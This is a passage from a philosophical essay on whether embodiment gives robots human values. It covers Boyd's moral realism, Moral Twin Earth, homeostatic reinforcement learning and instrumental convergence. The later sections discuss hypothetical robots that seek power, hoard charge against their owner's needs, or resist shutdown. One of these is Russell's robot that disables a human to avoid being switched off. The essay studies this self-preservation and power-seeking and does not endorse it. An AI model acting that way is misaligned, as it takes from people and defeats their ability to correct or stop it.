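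According to Boyd, a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs regulates the use of "good". Some of these needs are medical or physical. Others are probably psychological or social, such as the needs for friendship, cooperation, art and control over one's own life. In moderation, these goods support one another, and practices such as mutual respect, democracy and wide access to education help hold them together. Boyd calls this mutual support "homeostasis", extending the biological term to the balance among these goods. Actions are morally good to the extent that they promote these goods or the mechanisms that keep them in balance. Exactly which needs belong to the cluster is an empirical question.

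If this is right, a robot that learned the word "good" from people, deferred to them about difficult cases and corrected its mistakes could refer to moral goodness, and grounding would apply to values as well as to objects such as cups.

It would not settle the weights, however. Boyd argues that differences over weights matter less than philosophers suppose, because the goods usually go together in real circumstances. Moral theories that weigh friendship and independence differently still recommend much the same conduct in most actual cases. Boyd compares morality to designing a car, where economy, comfort and durability compete, but better engineering can improve all of them. The owner's household may well work like that over the years, but when two objects are falling and the robot can save only one, its choice depends on its weights.

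Boyd also accepts the motivational version of the objection almost word for word. Some philosophers reject moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, because they think moral judgements necessarily give people reasons to act and mere facts could not. Boyd denies that moral judgements necessarily do this. He thinks there could be nonhuman systems that understood the natural facts about goodness but were "entirely indifferent to them in choosing how to act".

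Boyd thinks that the connection between knowing what is good for people and caring about it is close but contingent in human beings. People find out how others are faring largely through sympathy, by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Sympathy also makes them feel distress at another's misfortune, so it provides both the knowledge and the motive. A person who doesn't care about others is therefore usually worse at judging what is good or bad for them. But a machine might make these judgments by applying a powerful theory of human psychology instead, and Boyd suggests that some sociopaths and con artists may already do this. Knowing what matters to people is therefore good evidence of caring about them only if the knowledge came through sympathy.

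### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons argue that Boyd is wrong even about reference. They adapt Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a distant planet called Twin Earth. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water", but its chemical structure is XYZ, not H₂O. Putnam thought that visitors from Earth who discovered this would conclude that the word "water" meant something different there. If an inhabitant pointed to a lake and said "that is water" and a visitor said "that is not water", both could be right.

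In the moral version of the story, the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" much as we do, to evaluate actions, people and institutions, but different properties regulate the words on the two planets. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, suppose that a consequentialist theory, which judges actions by their results, describes the property that regulates "right" on Earth. On Moral Twin Earth, the description comes from a deontological theory, which includes duties that hold even when breaking them would have better results. The argument then goes as follows:

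1. If Boyd's theory is correct, "right" refers on each planet to whatever property regulates its use there.
2. The regulating properties are different, so the two words have different meanings.
3. If an Earthling says that it is right to break a certain promise for the sake of a better result, and a Twin Earthling says that it is not right, they are therefore not contradicting each other.
4. But they plainly do seem to be disagreeing about what is right.
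5. So Boyd's theory gives the wrong account of what moral words mean.

The 1996 paper mostly uses Martians instead of Twin Earthlings. Horgan and Timmons ask readers to imagine Martians who meet humans, learn their languages and mix with them socially. They say the two groups would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morals. They call a theory "chauvinistic" if it ties the meaning of a word so closely to one group's standards that real disagreements with outsiders count as misunderstandings. They think the problem arises among humans too. Putnam and Robert Nozick disagreed about whether government spending on welfare was morally permissible, and each had thought through his position carefully. If different standards regulated their use of moral words, Boyd's theory would imply that they meant different things by those words and did not really disagree.

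The same could happen between the owner and the resale robot. Suppose she says that the cup is more valuable than the tablet, and the robot answers that it isn't. Attachment regulates her use of "valuable", while price regulates the robot's. On a theory like Boyd's, each of them may be saying something true about a different property, and the robot has grounded its word in the wrong one. If Horgan and Timmons are right about such cases, the owner and the robot mean the same thing by "valuable" and disagree about what to value. This dispute affects how we should describe the robot's mistake, but the robot lets the cup fall in either case.

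McPherson counts Moral Twin Earth as one of the two most influential semantic challenges to realism about values, and it has attracted many replies. In *Good on Twin Earth*, Sayre-McCord (1997) takes the argument seriously but thinks it is mistaken. He suggests that moral words track kinds that are significant for evaluation, whereas "water" tracks a kind that is significant for scientific explanation. To find the right kinds, a machine would need some grasp of what is significant for evaluation, and Harnad's procedure for grounding words in the senses does not obviously provide it.

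Dowell (2016), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, raises a more basic problem. Putnam asked English speakers to apply their own word, "water", to a liquid he described, whereas Horgan and Timmons ask them whether a word in an imaginary language that they don't speak means the same as "right". Dowell argues that knowing how to use a word does not equip anyone to answer this. What a word means depends on which theory of meaning best explains how its users communicate and coordinate, so untrained intuitions about it deserve no more trust than untrained intuitions about biological processes.

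Dowell supports this with evidence about how children learn words. The average child knows about 60,000 words by the end of high school, many of them learned from a single encounter. A blind child who comes across water only in bathtubs and cups may recognise it by taste and feel, while a sighted child who lives by the sea will recognise it differently. Both can use the word competently, although each child's method might fail in the other's surroundings. Children also learn moral words early, and Dowell finds it implausible that they must already have the skills of a linguist decoding an unknown language.

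This reply removes a piece of evidence against Boyd's theory without showing that the theory is true. It also makes referring to things rather easy. If a speaker needs only some method that works often enough in familiar surroundings, the robot might count as competent with "keepsake" because it looks for worn objects in places of honour. That method would work in this house but fail in one where the keepsakes are in a shoebox. A robot could refer to keepsakes this way without understanding why anyone keeps them.

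### Does guiding action fix what a word refers to?

Perhaps the role "ought" plays determines what it refers to. Matti Eklund raised this possibility in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), which, as McPherson's review explains, starts from the thought that we might have guided our lives by different concepts. *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund 2026) restates the problem by asking whether two words with the same "normative role" must refer to the same property. A word's normative role is whatever distinguishes its use from that of purely descriptive words, such as its role in guiding action.

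If two words can guide action in the same way but refer to different things, another community could have such a counterpart to our "ought", which we can call "ought*". It might be true that a robot ought to catch the cup and also true that it ought* to catch the tablet. If we protested that everyone ought to be guided by what they ought to do, the other community could answer that everyone ought* to be guided by what they ought* to do. Neither side would be making a factual mistake, and any argument for preferring one word seems to use that word or a related one.

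Eklund gives reasons to doubt that normative role fixes reference. Leading theories of reference include other factors, such as causes in Boyd's theory. It is also mysterious how a word's power to guide action could attach it to one property rather than another. The puzzle is mainly a problem for people who want reality itself to favour some actions over others. Eklund is tempted to say that there are facts about what we ought to do and facts about what we ought* to do, and that there is no further question about which to follow.

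An agent that knew both sets of facts would still have to decide which to act on. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) describes a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who has learned the truths that each community expresses and has to decide which of them to consult. A robot that had thoroughly learned its owner's values and also had its own would face the same decision, whatever the correct theory of reference is.

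The opposite answer to Eklund's question would help the advocates of embodiment more. Suppose that any word with the action-guiding role of "ought" refers to what really ought to be done. A robot that used such a word to conclude that it "ought" to save the tablet would then have a false belief. If it discovered the error, its behaviour should change, because the word guides what it does. This is the most promising route from knowledge to conduct that the theory of reference offers, but it works only for a robot that already holds its choices to a standard it might have misunderstood. The resale robot only multiplies prices by probabilities, so it has no such word, and handling cups would not give it one.

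### Concepts that already contain an evaluation

People use "good" and "ought" to recommend things without saying much about what those things are like. Other words seem to describe and evaluate at the same time, and philosophers call the concepts behind them "thick". Calling a remark cruel conveys something about its speaker's attitude to another person's pain and also condemns the remark. "Fragile keepsake" is a milder case. Labelling a parcel "fragile" gives the courier a reason to take care, and calling a chipped cup a keepsake gives a reason not to throw it away. If nobody can separate the description from the evaluation in such concepts, a machine that properly grounded "keepsake" would have learned something about value.

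In *Moral Arguments*, Foot (1958) argues against the idea that people can accept every fact and then evaluate as they please. The philosopher R. M. Hare had described someone who listens to everything an opponent says and then rejects the moral conclusion. Foot asks how he can do this, since nobody would suggest that a man might listen to all the evidence about the shape of the earth and then ask why he should believe it was round. Foot's best-known example is the word "rude". Behaviour is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect, so someone who admits that a remark did this cannot deny that it was rude.

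John McDowell developed the point in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), and Bernard Williams made a related argument in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). McDowell doubts that someone with no idea why people object to cruelty could learn to apply "cruel" correctly to new cases. They could if the word's meaning were a neutral description with a negative attitude attached, because they could learn the description by itself. Reading a shy person's diary aloud, locking a child in a dark room and encouraging a hope one knows to be false may all be cruel, but they share no neutral feature that would help a newcomer recognize another case. To do that, the newcomer has to understand what people find objectionable about them.

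Keepsakes are just as varied. The owner might keep a cinema ticket, a jar of odd buttons and an unpaid parking fine because they remind her of her husband. She might also keep a box of his tax returns because her accountant told her to. To recognise that the parking fine is a keepsake and the tax returns are not, and to make similar distinctions in other houses, a robot would have to understand a good deal about grief and affection. Harnad's system builds "zebra" out of "horse" and "stripes", and that method looks inadequate for this task. This is a serious problem for the informational version of the objection, because the robot can't fully master the concept of a keepsake without knowing that keepsakes matter to people.

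Some philosophers think McDowell exaggerates. In "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that people learn such words from a limited number of examples, so the examples must share some pattern that a learner can pick up, even if nobody can state it briefly. A machine might then learn the pattern without understanding the point. But to cover every new case, the pattern would have to follow human concerns very closely, so a machine that learned it could still predict what people care about.

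The motivational version has a better answer, which is that an agent can grasp the point of a concept without sharing it. An atheist who has studied a religion can tell which remarks its followers will find blasphemous, including remarks nobody has made before. A skilled torturer needs to understand cruelty very well. Williams accepted that an insightful observer can come to understand and anticipate how people use a thick concept without holding their values. McDowell's argument about new cases also requires only that outsiders try to make sense of what the community cares about. Even in Foot's example, someone could agree that a remark was rude and be pleased with it.

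In other papers, McDowell also defended a much stronger claim, that a virtuous person's way of seeing a situation can be enough to move them. On this view, someone who sees a friend's distress and feels no inclination to help does not see quite what the virtuous person sees. Applied to the robot, this would mean that it hadn't completely understood "keepsake" until it was inclined to save the cup. The motivational version can accommodate this claim. If complete understanding includes the right inclinations, then a machine that can discriminate, identify and describe keepsakes, as Harnad's test requires, may still lack complete understanding. Advocates of embodiment would need to explain why learning through a body should also produce those inclinations.

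### What is left of the two versions

Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" does not support the informational version of the objection, because facts about what people value are still facts. Thick concepts also count against that version. But the objection still raises a problem about how much things matter. Suppose the tablet holds the only recordings of the husband's voice, so that it is now a keepsake too. A robot with a perfect grasp of the concept of a keepsake would know that both objects matter to the owner, but it would have to learn from her which one matters more.

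The motivational version of the objection is stronger. On the Humean theory, a robot that knows what its owner treasures won't protect it without something like a desire to do so. Critics of that theory can reply that a robot that really understood would be moved to act. But then its ability to sort keepsakes from rubbish is not enough to show that it really understands, and its owner would have to see which object it tries to catch when things fall.

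## Whose needs decide what is relevant to an embodied agent?

A robot that recognises every keepsake in the house will protect them only if it also has something like a desire to do so. Animals have desires that nobody designed, and many biologists, psychologists and philosophers trace these to the needs of the animal's body. They think the same needs determine which parts of its surroundings the animal notices. A robot with needs might then also acquire a sense of how much things matter, which grounding leaves out. But that sense would reflect the robot's needs, and the owner wants her cup saved because of her own needs.

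### The same room for a person, a dog and a fly

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt*, "environment", for the world as a particular animal perceives it and acts on it. His best-known example, in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), is a tick waiting on a twig. The smell of butyric acid from the skin of mammals makes the tick let go. If it lands on something warm, it looks for a hairless patch and bores in. It has no sense of taste and will suck up any liquid at the right temperature. The colours and birdsong of the wood are not part of its world, since they do not help it find blood.

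Uexküll also published three pictures of one room, showing what it contains for a person, a dog and a fly. The person has chairs to sit on, a desk to write at and books to read. The dog has the seats and the food, but the bookcase is only an obstacle. The fly has the lamp, whatever is on the table to eat or drink, and a lot of surface to walk on.

A single animal's world can change too. When a hermit crab has lost the sea anemones that protect its shell, it plants a new one there. If the crab has no shell, it tries to crawl inside the anemone, and if it is hungry enough, it eats the anemone. The crab's eyes and claws are the same in each case, as is the anemone, and only the crab's needs differ.

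Roboticists often borrow the word *Umwelt* for any surroundings a robot can sense and act on. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) point out that Uexküll meant a world in which things have significance for the animal, and that he connected this significance with how the animal keeps itself alive.

The psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance is similar, but it leaves needs out. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), Gibson defined affordances as what the environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A flat surface at knee height affords sitting, so a chair that affords sitting to an adult may not afford it to a toddler. William Warren measured an affordance of this kind in 1984 by asking short and tall people which stairs they could climb. Both groups put the limit at a step about 0.88 times their own leg length.

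Gibson insisted that an affordance exists whether or not the observer needs it, though needs affect which affordances people notice. A postbox affords posting letters even to someone who has no letter to post. If he is right, an agent can perceive what it could do without knowing what is worth doing. The home-care robot can learn that the cup is within reach and affords lifting, filling and dropping, and still not know whether to reach for it.

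### Why sensors and motors are not enough

In "Understanding Natural Language", a 1979 paper about what it takes to follow a story, the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Readers understand a story about guilt or folly partly because guilt and folly could matter in their own lives. Haugeland concluded that only a being that cares about who it is can really read.

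Putting a computer in a robot's body might not be enough to give it something to care about. The enactive approach to the mind, which the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch introduced in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), explains why. Later versions of the approach begin with the living cell. A cell's chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals from drifting apart, so the reactions can continue. If either fails, the cell dies. Things outside the cell acquire meaning through this constant self-production. For example, sugar is food for a bacterium only because the bacterium's metabolism can use it.

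Self-production alone provides a very crude standard. A cell either keeps going or it doesn't, so anything that doesn't kill it would be equally good. Ezequiel Di Paolo, another leading figure in the approach, therefore added a requirement he called adaptivity. An adaptive system registers whether it is drifting towards the limit of what it can survive, and acts to reverse the drift. A bacterium, for example, changes direction when the food around it thins out, long before it starves. Adaptivity makes some survivable conditions better than others for the system, which first gives the theory room for anything like evaluative weight.

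Froese and Ziemke argue that a robot needs both properties before anything can matter to it. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who considered a torpedo that senses its target and steers towards it. The torpedo's goal belongs to the people who fired it. Jonas argued that an organism differs from the torpedo because it has to keep going to exist, whereas a torpedo in storage is still a torpedo. Froese and Ziemke call the organism's way of existing "being by doing", and note that a robot remains the same robot when its power runs out.

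Engineers might respond by adding motives. The psychologist Domenico Parisi described a robot with two extra inputs, for hunger and thirst, that influence where it goes. Froese and Ziemke reply that these inputs only make the path from sensors to motors more complicated. "Hunger" and "thirst" are the programmer's labels, and calling the robot thirsty is a metaphor.

Froese and Ziemke make a related point about an imaginary robot that has to keep moving on a table without falling off. Its designers could add a rule that it must also stay on the left half. Crossing the middle would then count as a failure, but only for the designers. The example is more convincing for the added rule than for the original one, since a fall could break the robot. They would presumably answer that a robot that does not produce itself has no stake in staying intact. They admit, though, that their link between metabolism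 and meaning does not follow by strict logic, and ask readers to judge it by how coherent the whole theory is.

A robot that makes its own parts is far beyond current engineering. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, consider an easier route, in which a robot acquires self-sustaining patterns of behaviour, like habits. Their human examples include smoking and drinking coffee in the morning. A habit can supply norms of a sort, because some events keep it going and others disrupt it.

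Smoking is an awkward example for anyone hoping to get good values from habits, because the habit persists even though it harms the smoker. A robot that dusted the teacup every morning might come to treat a broken cup as a disruption, but a habit of wiping the tablet's screen would give it the same sort of reason to save the tablet.

### Need as a distance from a target

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put the link between need and value into mathematics. Most models of reinforcement learning take the reward as given, but theirs calculates it from the state of the body. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the current values of an animal's internal variables, such as its water, glucose and temperature. Each has a set point, h₁\*, h₂\* and so on, which is the value at which the body works best. The animal's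 drive measures how far it is from all its set points:

D(H) = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

H stands for all the current values together, and the constants n and m control how drive grows with distance. If an outcome changes the internal variables by an amount K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

If n is 2 and m is 1, the drive is the squared distance. Suppose a thirsty person is 4 units short of water and each glass supplies 2. The first glass reduces the drive from 4² = 16 to 2² = 4, so its reward is 12. A robot that is 4 units short of charge has the same drive, but water does not reduce it.

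| Outcome | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person drinks a first glass | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Person drinks a second glass | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Person drinks a third glass | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Robot receives a glass of water | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Robot receives a glass that leaks into its casing | 16 | 17 | −1 |
| Robot receives 2 units of charge | 16 | 4 | 12 |

The person's third glass has a negative reward because it takes them past the set point. In the row with the leak, the robot has a second variable, the dampness of its casing, which the water moves 1 unit from its set point. If the chance of a leak is one in ten, the glass is worth −0.1 to the robot on average. Both agents use the same formula and could know the same things about water, but they value it differently because they need different things.

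Squared distance treats each need separately, but real needs compete. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus. Their model reproduces this competition when n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the first glass is still worth 12 to someone who is only thirsty, but only about 6.1 to someone who is also 4 units short of food. An engineer could add the safety of the owner's belongings to a robot's drive, but with these settings the robot would value the cup less whenever its battery was low.

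Keramati and Gutkin also proved that seeking this kind of reward amounts to looking after the body, provided that the animal discounts later rewards relative to sooner ones. The behaviour that earns the most reward then also minimises discounted deviations from the set points over time. Without discounting, gains and losses along the way cancel out, and the total depends only on the state in which the animal starts and finishes. An animal that nearly died of thirst before reaching a river would earn as much reward as one that had stayed comfortable throughout, if both started and finished in the same state.

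An animal cannot wait for digestion to find out what a mouthful was worth, so in the model it estimates K from taste and smell. This helps explain an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount of water put straight into the stomach. It may also explain why animals like saccharin, which has no calories. So even when an animal is weighing its own needs, it can value a sign that a need is being met although the need is not.

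The teacup has no weight in any of these calculations because catching it would not charge the robot's battery. Catching it would not change the owner's water, glucose or temperature either, so a drive made up only of those variables would also give the cup a weight of 0 for her. To represent her attachment, someone would have to add a variable, perhaps for how close she feels to her husband, and work out its set point and how far losing the cup would move her from it.

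The formula cannot settle these questions because the set points are inputs to it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution may have tuned them in animals. For a robot, engineers would have to choose the set points or design a process to choose them. Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains how needs could turn into weights, but two agents with the same world model and different needs would get different weights.

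### A body very much like ours

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that what people find relevant depends on much more than a few internal variables. His *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) examined attempts to base AI on the work of Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who emphasised skilled, practical dealings with things over detached thought. Decades earlier, in *What Computers Can't Do*, he had suggested that people are distinguished from machines by an "involved, self-moving, material body".

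One of Dreyfus's examples is a bet on a horse race. A bettor can usually rely on the horse's age, jockey and past performance. But the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, or the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, and either fact could decide the race. This is another form of the frame problem, since almost anything might matter. People avoid the problem, he says, because experience changes how situations look to them. In a classroom they ignore the chalk dust in the corners, but when it gets too warm, they feel drawn to open a window.

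Dreyfus found that the builders of earlier machines had avoided this problem. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots that responded directly to the world, but only to fixed features of it. Phil Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played a computer game by treating a nearby block of ice as something to kick, but its rules determined in advance which things could be relevant. Dreyfus had more hope for the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of the brain, in which past successes and failures give new stimuli their significance.

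Dreyfus thought Freeman's model left a big problem unsolved, because what counts as success depends on who is trying. He argued that a machine would find the same things significant that people do only if its program modelled "a body very much like ours" in detail, including what people need and want, what pleases or hurts them, how they move and what culture they grew up in. He thought such detailed models "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world".

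His argument also challenges giving a robot a weight of 10 for the cup and 3 for the tablet. Heidegger had warned that attaching values to neutral objects only adds more meaningless facts. That warning is too strong, because a weight that helps choose the robot's movements does more than record a fact. But fixed weights are crude. If the owner had just fallen and needed the tablet to call an ambulance, she would want the robot to save the tablet, but the weights would still favor the cup.

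Language models are evidence against part of Dreyfus's conclusion. He thought that a machine without a detailed model of the human body and its motives could not learn to act intelligently in the human world. As Heylighen argues, language models have no bodies, yet they learn from human writing what people consider relevant. A language model can easily explain why a jockey's quarrel might affect a race. But it has no stake in the race, and Dreyfus's claim about what has significance *for* a machine is harder to refute.

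Froese and Ziemke agree with Dreyfus that nobody can model a human body in the necessary detail, and add that the same is true of even the simplest organism. They propose to find the minimal conditions under which anything would matter to an artificial agent. This is a sensible way to study life, but it leaves out the kind of relevance Dreyfus was asking about. An agent that met these conditions might value some chemical as a bacterium values sugar, but have no use for things that matter to people, such as teacups.

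### The dilemma

Nothing matters to a robot that has no needs, and if a robot has needs of its own, how much things matter to it depends on those needs, not ours. Advocates of embodiment who expect a body to supply human values have to explain how it could do so in either case.

A robot with no needs of its own could still act on what matters to people. Jonas's torpedo reaches its target without caring about it, and a home-care robot that cared about nothing could still catch the cup if its designers had given it the owner's priorities. Some owners might prefer such a robot. This is a problem for advocates of embodiment because the robot's priorities would come from people, through programming or training, and not from its body.

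Heylighen doubts that present robots have needs in the required sense. An animal is a continuous flow of matter and energy that will stop unless the animal acts to maintain it, so a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water. A robot is mostly hard, inert material and requires only electricity as input. Heylighen thinks such bodies lack the "inherent vulnerability" of living things, but does not claim that only biological organisms could ever have feelings.

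A robot with a flat battery usually needs only a charger, whereas water cannot revive an animal that has died of thirst. This difference between robots and living things is not absolute. Embryos frozen in fertility clinics stop metabolising for years and can still develop after they thaw. Robots also wear out, and their batteries slowly lose charge even in storage.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, sets a less demanding standard. Zare asks what an artificial agent would need for an emotion to be its own, besides an internal representation of fear or gratitude that affects its behaviour. One condition is regulatory embodiment, which need not copy mammalian physiology. A robot's needs might concern its battery, sensor damage, computing congestion or loss of control over its own actions. These needs count only if they redirect the robot's attention and behaviour without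 anyone prompting it.

Zare contrasts a low battery with a sentence about a low battery. A language model can ignore the sentence, and a later sentence can contradict it, but a flat battery limits what the robot can do. Zare therefore classes robots built around homeostatic drives as having grounded emotional states, though not a lasting character. Froese and Ziemke would probably say that many of these robots are only metaphorically in need.

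Even with this more generous view of robots, Zare does not expect their needs to align them with people: "Endogenous stakes do not guarantee human-compatible values." A robot that needed to keep control over its own actions, for example, might treat its owner's attempt to stop it as a harm, and Zare warns that a self-preserving system can be dangerous. Zare's other two conditions for character are a continuous history and an integrated model of the self, but an agent could meet all three and still organise itself around indefensible ends. Someone has to make a moral judgement about which of its responses are appropriate, because the architecture does not supply one.

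Froese and Ziemke's proposal makes the problem worse. They think an agent's goals are its own only if the agent produces its own identity, so they want designers to create conditions in which an agent can form itself, instead of building it directly. Designers would then have even less say over what the agent came to value. That helps if the purpose is to study life, but it is a poor way to build a robot that is supposed to look after someone's things.

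One possible way out is that an agent's need can concern another agent. A mother's need to know that her child is safe is her own, although it is about the child. A robot might likewise need its owner to be well, which is roughly what Kadambi and colleagues hope for and what researchers who simulate coupled agents try to produce. But this need would not come from the robot's hardware in the way that its need for charge does. The robot stops working when its battery runs out, whereas it could go on working after the cup had broken and the owner had begun to cry. Parents need their children to be safe because they evolved to, and the robot's need for its owner to be happy would have to come from something other than evolution.

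## Would an embodied agent's needs bring it into conflict with people?

A robot with needs of its own would compete with people for whatever met those needs, such as electricity during a power cut. A robot without needs might also compete for electricity, because it can't work with a flat battery, but a robot with needs has a reason to compete that doesn't depend on its work.

### Why different goals favour the same means

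Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals may still cause harm, because intelligent systems tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers take care to prevent it. One of his examples is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Wealth and a long life would help it do that, even though nobody gave it those goals. As Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains, the robot needs computing power and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it will develop subgoals of getting more of both. It might also copy itself so that losing one copy would matter less.

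In a 2012 paper, Bostrom generalised this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, according to which some intermediate goals raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a resource's usefulness does not by itself determine what an agent will do to get it. That also depends on how much weight the agent gives to what it would have to sacrifice. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Similarly, a home-care robot that could use the socket powering its owner's heater might leave the heater plugged in if it gave enough weight to keeping her warm.

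### One outcome or three

Suppose a robot can either let its battery run flat and stay in the hall permanently (A), or recharge and end up in the kitchen (B), the garden (C) or the workshop (D). All we know about its goal is that someone drew the rewards for the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that the robot must recharge to reach its best outcome is 3/4. If recharging kept 99 outcomes open instead of three, that probability would be 99/100.

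*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result that does not depend on random draws. There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards, such as 10, 7, 3 and 1, to the four outcomes. The 10 goes to A in 6 of them and to B, C or D in the other 18. Turner and colleagues call the full set of reassignments the "orbit" of a reward function. Their theorem compares the sets of long-run outcomes that remain open after two actions. If the first set contains a relabelled copy of the second, then for any reward function, at least as many members of its orbit favour the first set as favour the second. Here {B, C, D} contains a copy of {A}, because we can swap the labels A and B.

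The original theorem guarantees only that A does not win the majority. A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), gives a stronger bound for a small environment with a shutdown state, where avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit. The imbalance can be greater in larger environments. In Pac-Man, a player who dies at once can reach only the "game over" screen, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other final states. Most ways of rewarding those states favour staying alive, even though most of these reward schemes look nothing like the game's score.

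Turner and colleagues also consider a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase removes options, so optimal policies tend not to break it straight away. The home-care robot would have a similar reason to keep the teacup whole, but it would have the same reason to keep the tablet whole, so the theorem gives it no basis for choosing which one to catch.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe all of them, and that it follows the best possible policy. The result about long-run outcomes also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward, so that a reward next year counts as much as one today. An agent that cared only about its next step would gain nothing from keeping later options open. An environment that is irregular enough may also lack the symmetries the theorem requires.

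Applying the theorem to trained agents requires assuming that they find the best policy and that they pursue their reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained agents rarely find the best policy, and the agents may not be pursuing their reward either. A later version of the paper states the assumption that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, and says it is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, and false in others. Designers also choose rewards deliberately instead of shuffling them. If they give a high reward for shutting down on request, the number of other possible rewards doesn't matter. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and say that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else.

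Thorstad argues that counting outcomes is unreliable. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the robot's case, we could divide outcome A into nine versions in which it stands in the hall having nine different dreams. The best of the twelve outcomes would then require a flat battery in three-quarters of the assignments, so most assignments would now favour not recharging. If counting outcomes is a sound method, engineers could make robots safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible robot would treat all nine dreams as equivalent to being off, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states.

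A robot, though, has a reason to recharge that does not depend on counting states. It can't wash dishes, guard a warehouse or steal jewellery with a flat battery, and a broken arm would hinder all three. But a flat battery is much less final than the "game over" screen, because someone can recharge it. A robot that expects its owner to switch it back on tomorrow loses only a day's work if she switches it off tonight.

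### Charge as a means and as an end

Self-maintenance is only a means for a robot that looks after itself in order to work, but regulatory embodiment makes it an end as well. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, for example, rewards an agent directly for bringing its internal state closer to its set points. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) argues that these set points should concern what the agent needs to function, and that its body should be vulnerable, so that a poor internal state makes it harder for the agent to look after itself.

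Suppose that during a power cut the house has one power bank, which holds 2 units of charge, and the owner wants it for her phone. Two robots are each 4 units short of charge, and each gives a weight of 10 to her having the power bank. The first robot values charge only for the work it makes possible. If the only job left is dusting a shelf, worth 3, it gives her the power bank. If it has to bring her medicine from upstairs, worth 50, it keeps the power bank, and she would probably agree.

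The second robot has the same jobs, but it also has a drive equal to the square of its shortage. The 2 units are worth 12 to it, as in the earlier table, so it keeps the power bank even if all its work is done. If it were only 2 units short, the charge would be worth 4, and with no work left it would hand the power bank over. Its behaviour towards its owner therefore depends on its battery level as well as how much weight it gives her.

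The first robot is safer only if it has good goals. A robot whose goal was to protect resale value might keep the power bank so it could guard the tablet all night. When a robot treats charge as a means, its self-maintenance is as good or bad as the work it supports. If it also treats charge as an end, it has another reason to maintain itself, one the owner may not share even when the robot's other goals are excellent.

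Whether a robot with needs would resist being switched off depends on what it needs. Switching it off doesn't immediately drain its battery, so a need for charge alone gives it little reason to object, especially if it is fully charged and expects someone to keep it that way. A need to keep control of its own actions, as in Zare's example, would give it a much stronger reason. Designers who want to give a robot needs should therefore think carefully about which ones to include and whether a shortage still counts while the robot is off.

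### LeCun and Zador against Russell

In 2019 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American that nobody needed to fear an accidental takeover by machines. Their article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, distinguishes intelligence from the goals it serves. Natural selection gave animals both intelligence and a survival instinct, but AI systems did not evolve that way and so did not need the instinct. They also pointed out that even intelligent animals do not always seek to dominate. Orangutans, which are among the most intelligent, live largely alone, and female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies.

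The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a simple decision problem in an online discussion reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the risk, the best policy is to press the button. If the reward is 1 and there is a one per cent chance that the human will intervene, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it doesn't press the button and 1 if it does. Russell argued that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to reach this result.

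LeCun replied that the robot has no more reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, and its owner can then turn it off. He also argued that only a very stupid designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. In Russell's example, any penalty above 0.01 for pressing the button would be enough. LeCun thought that designers could add new terms to the objective when problems appeared, and that specialised machines could stop one that went wrong. Zador doubted that attacking people would often be the best plan for a robot that was not all-powerful, since people might retaliate.

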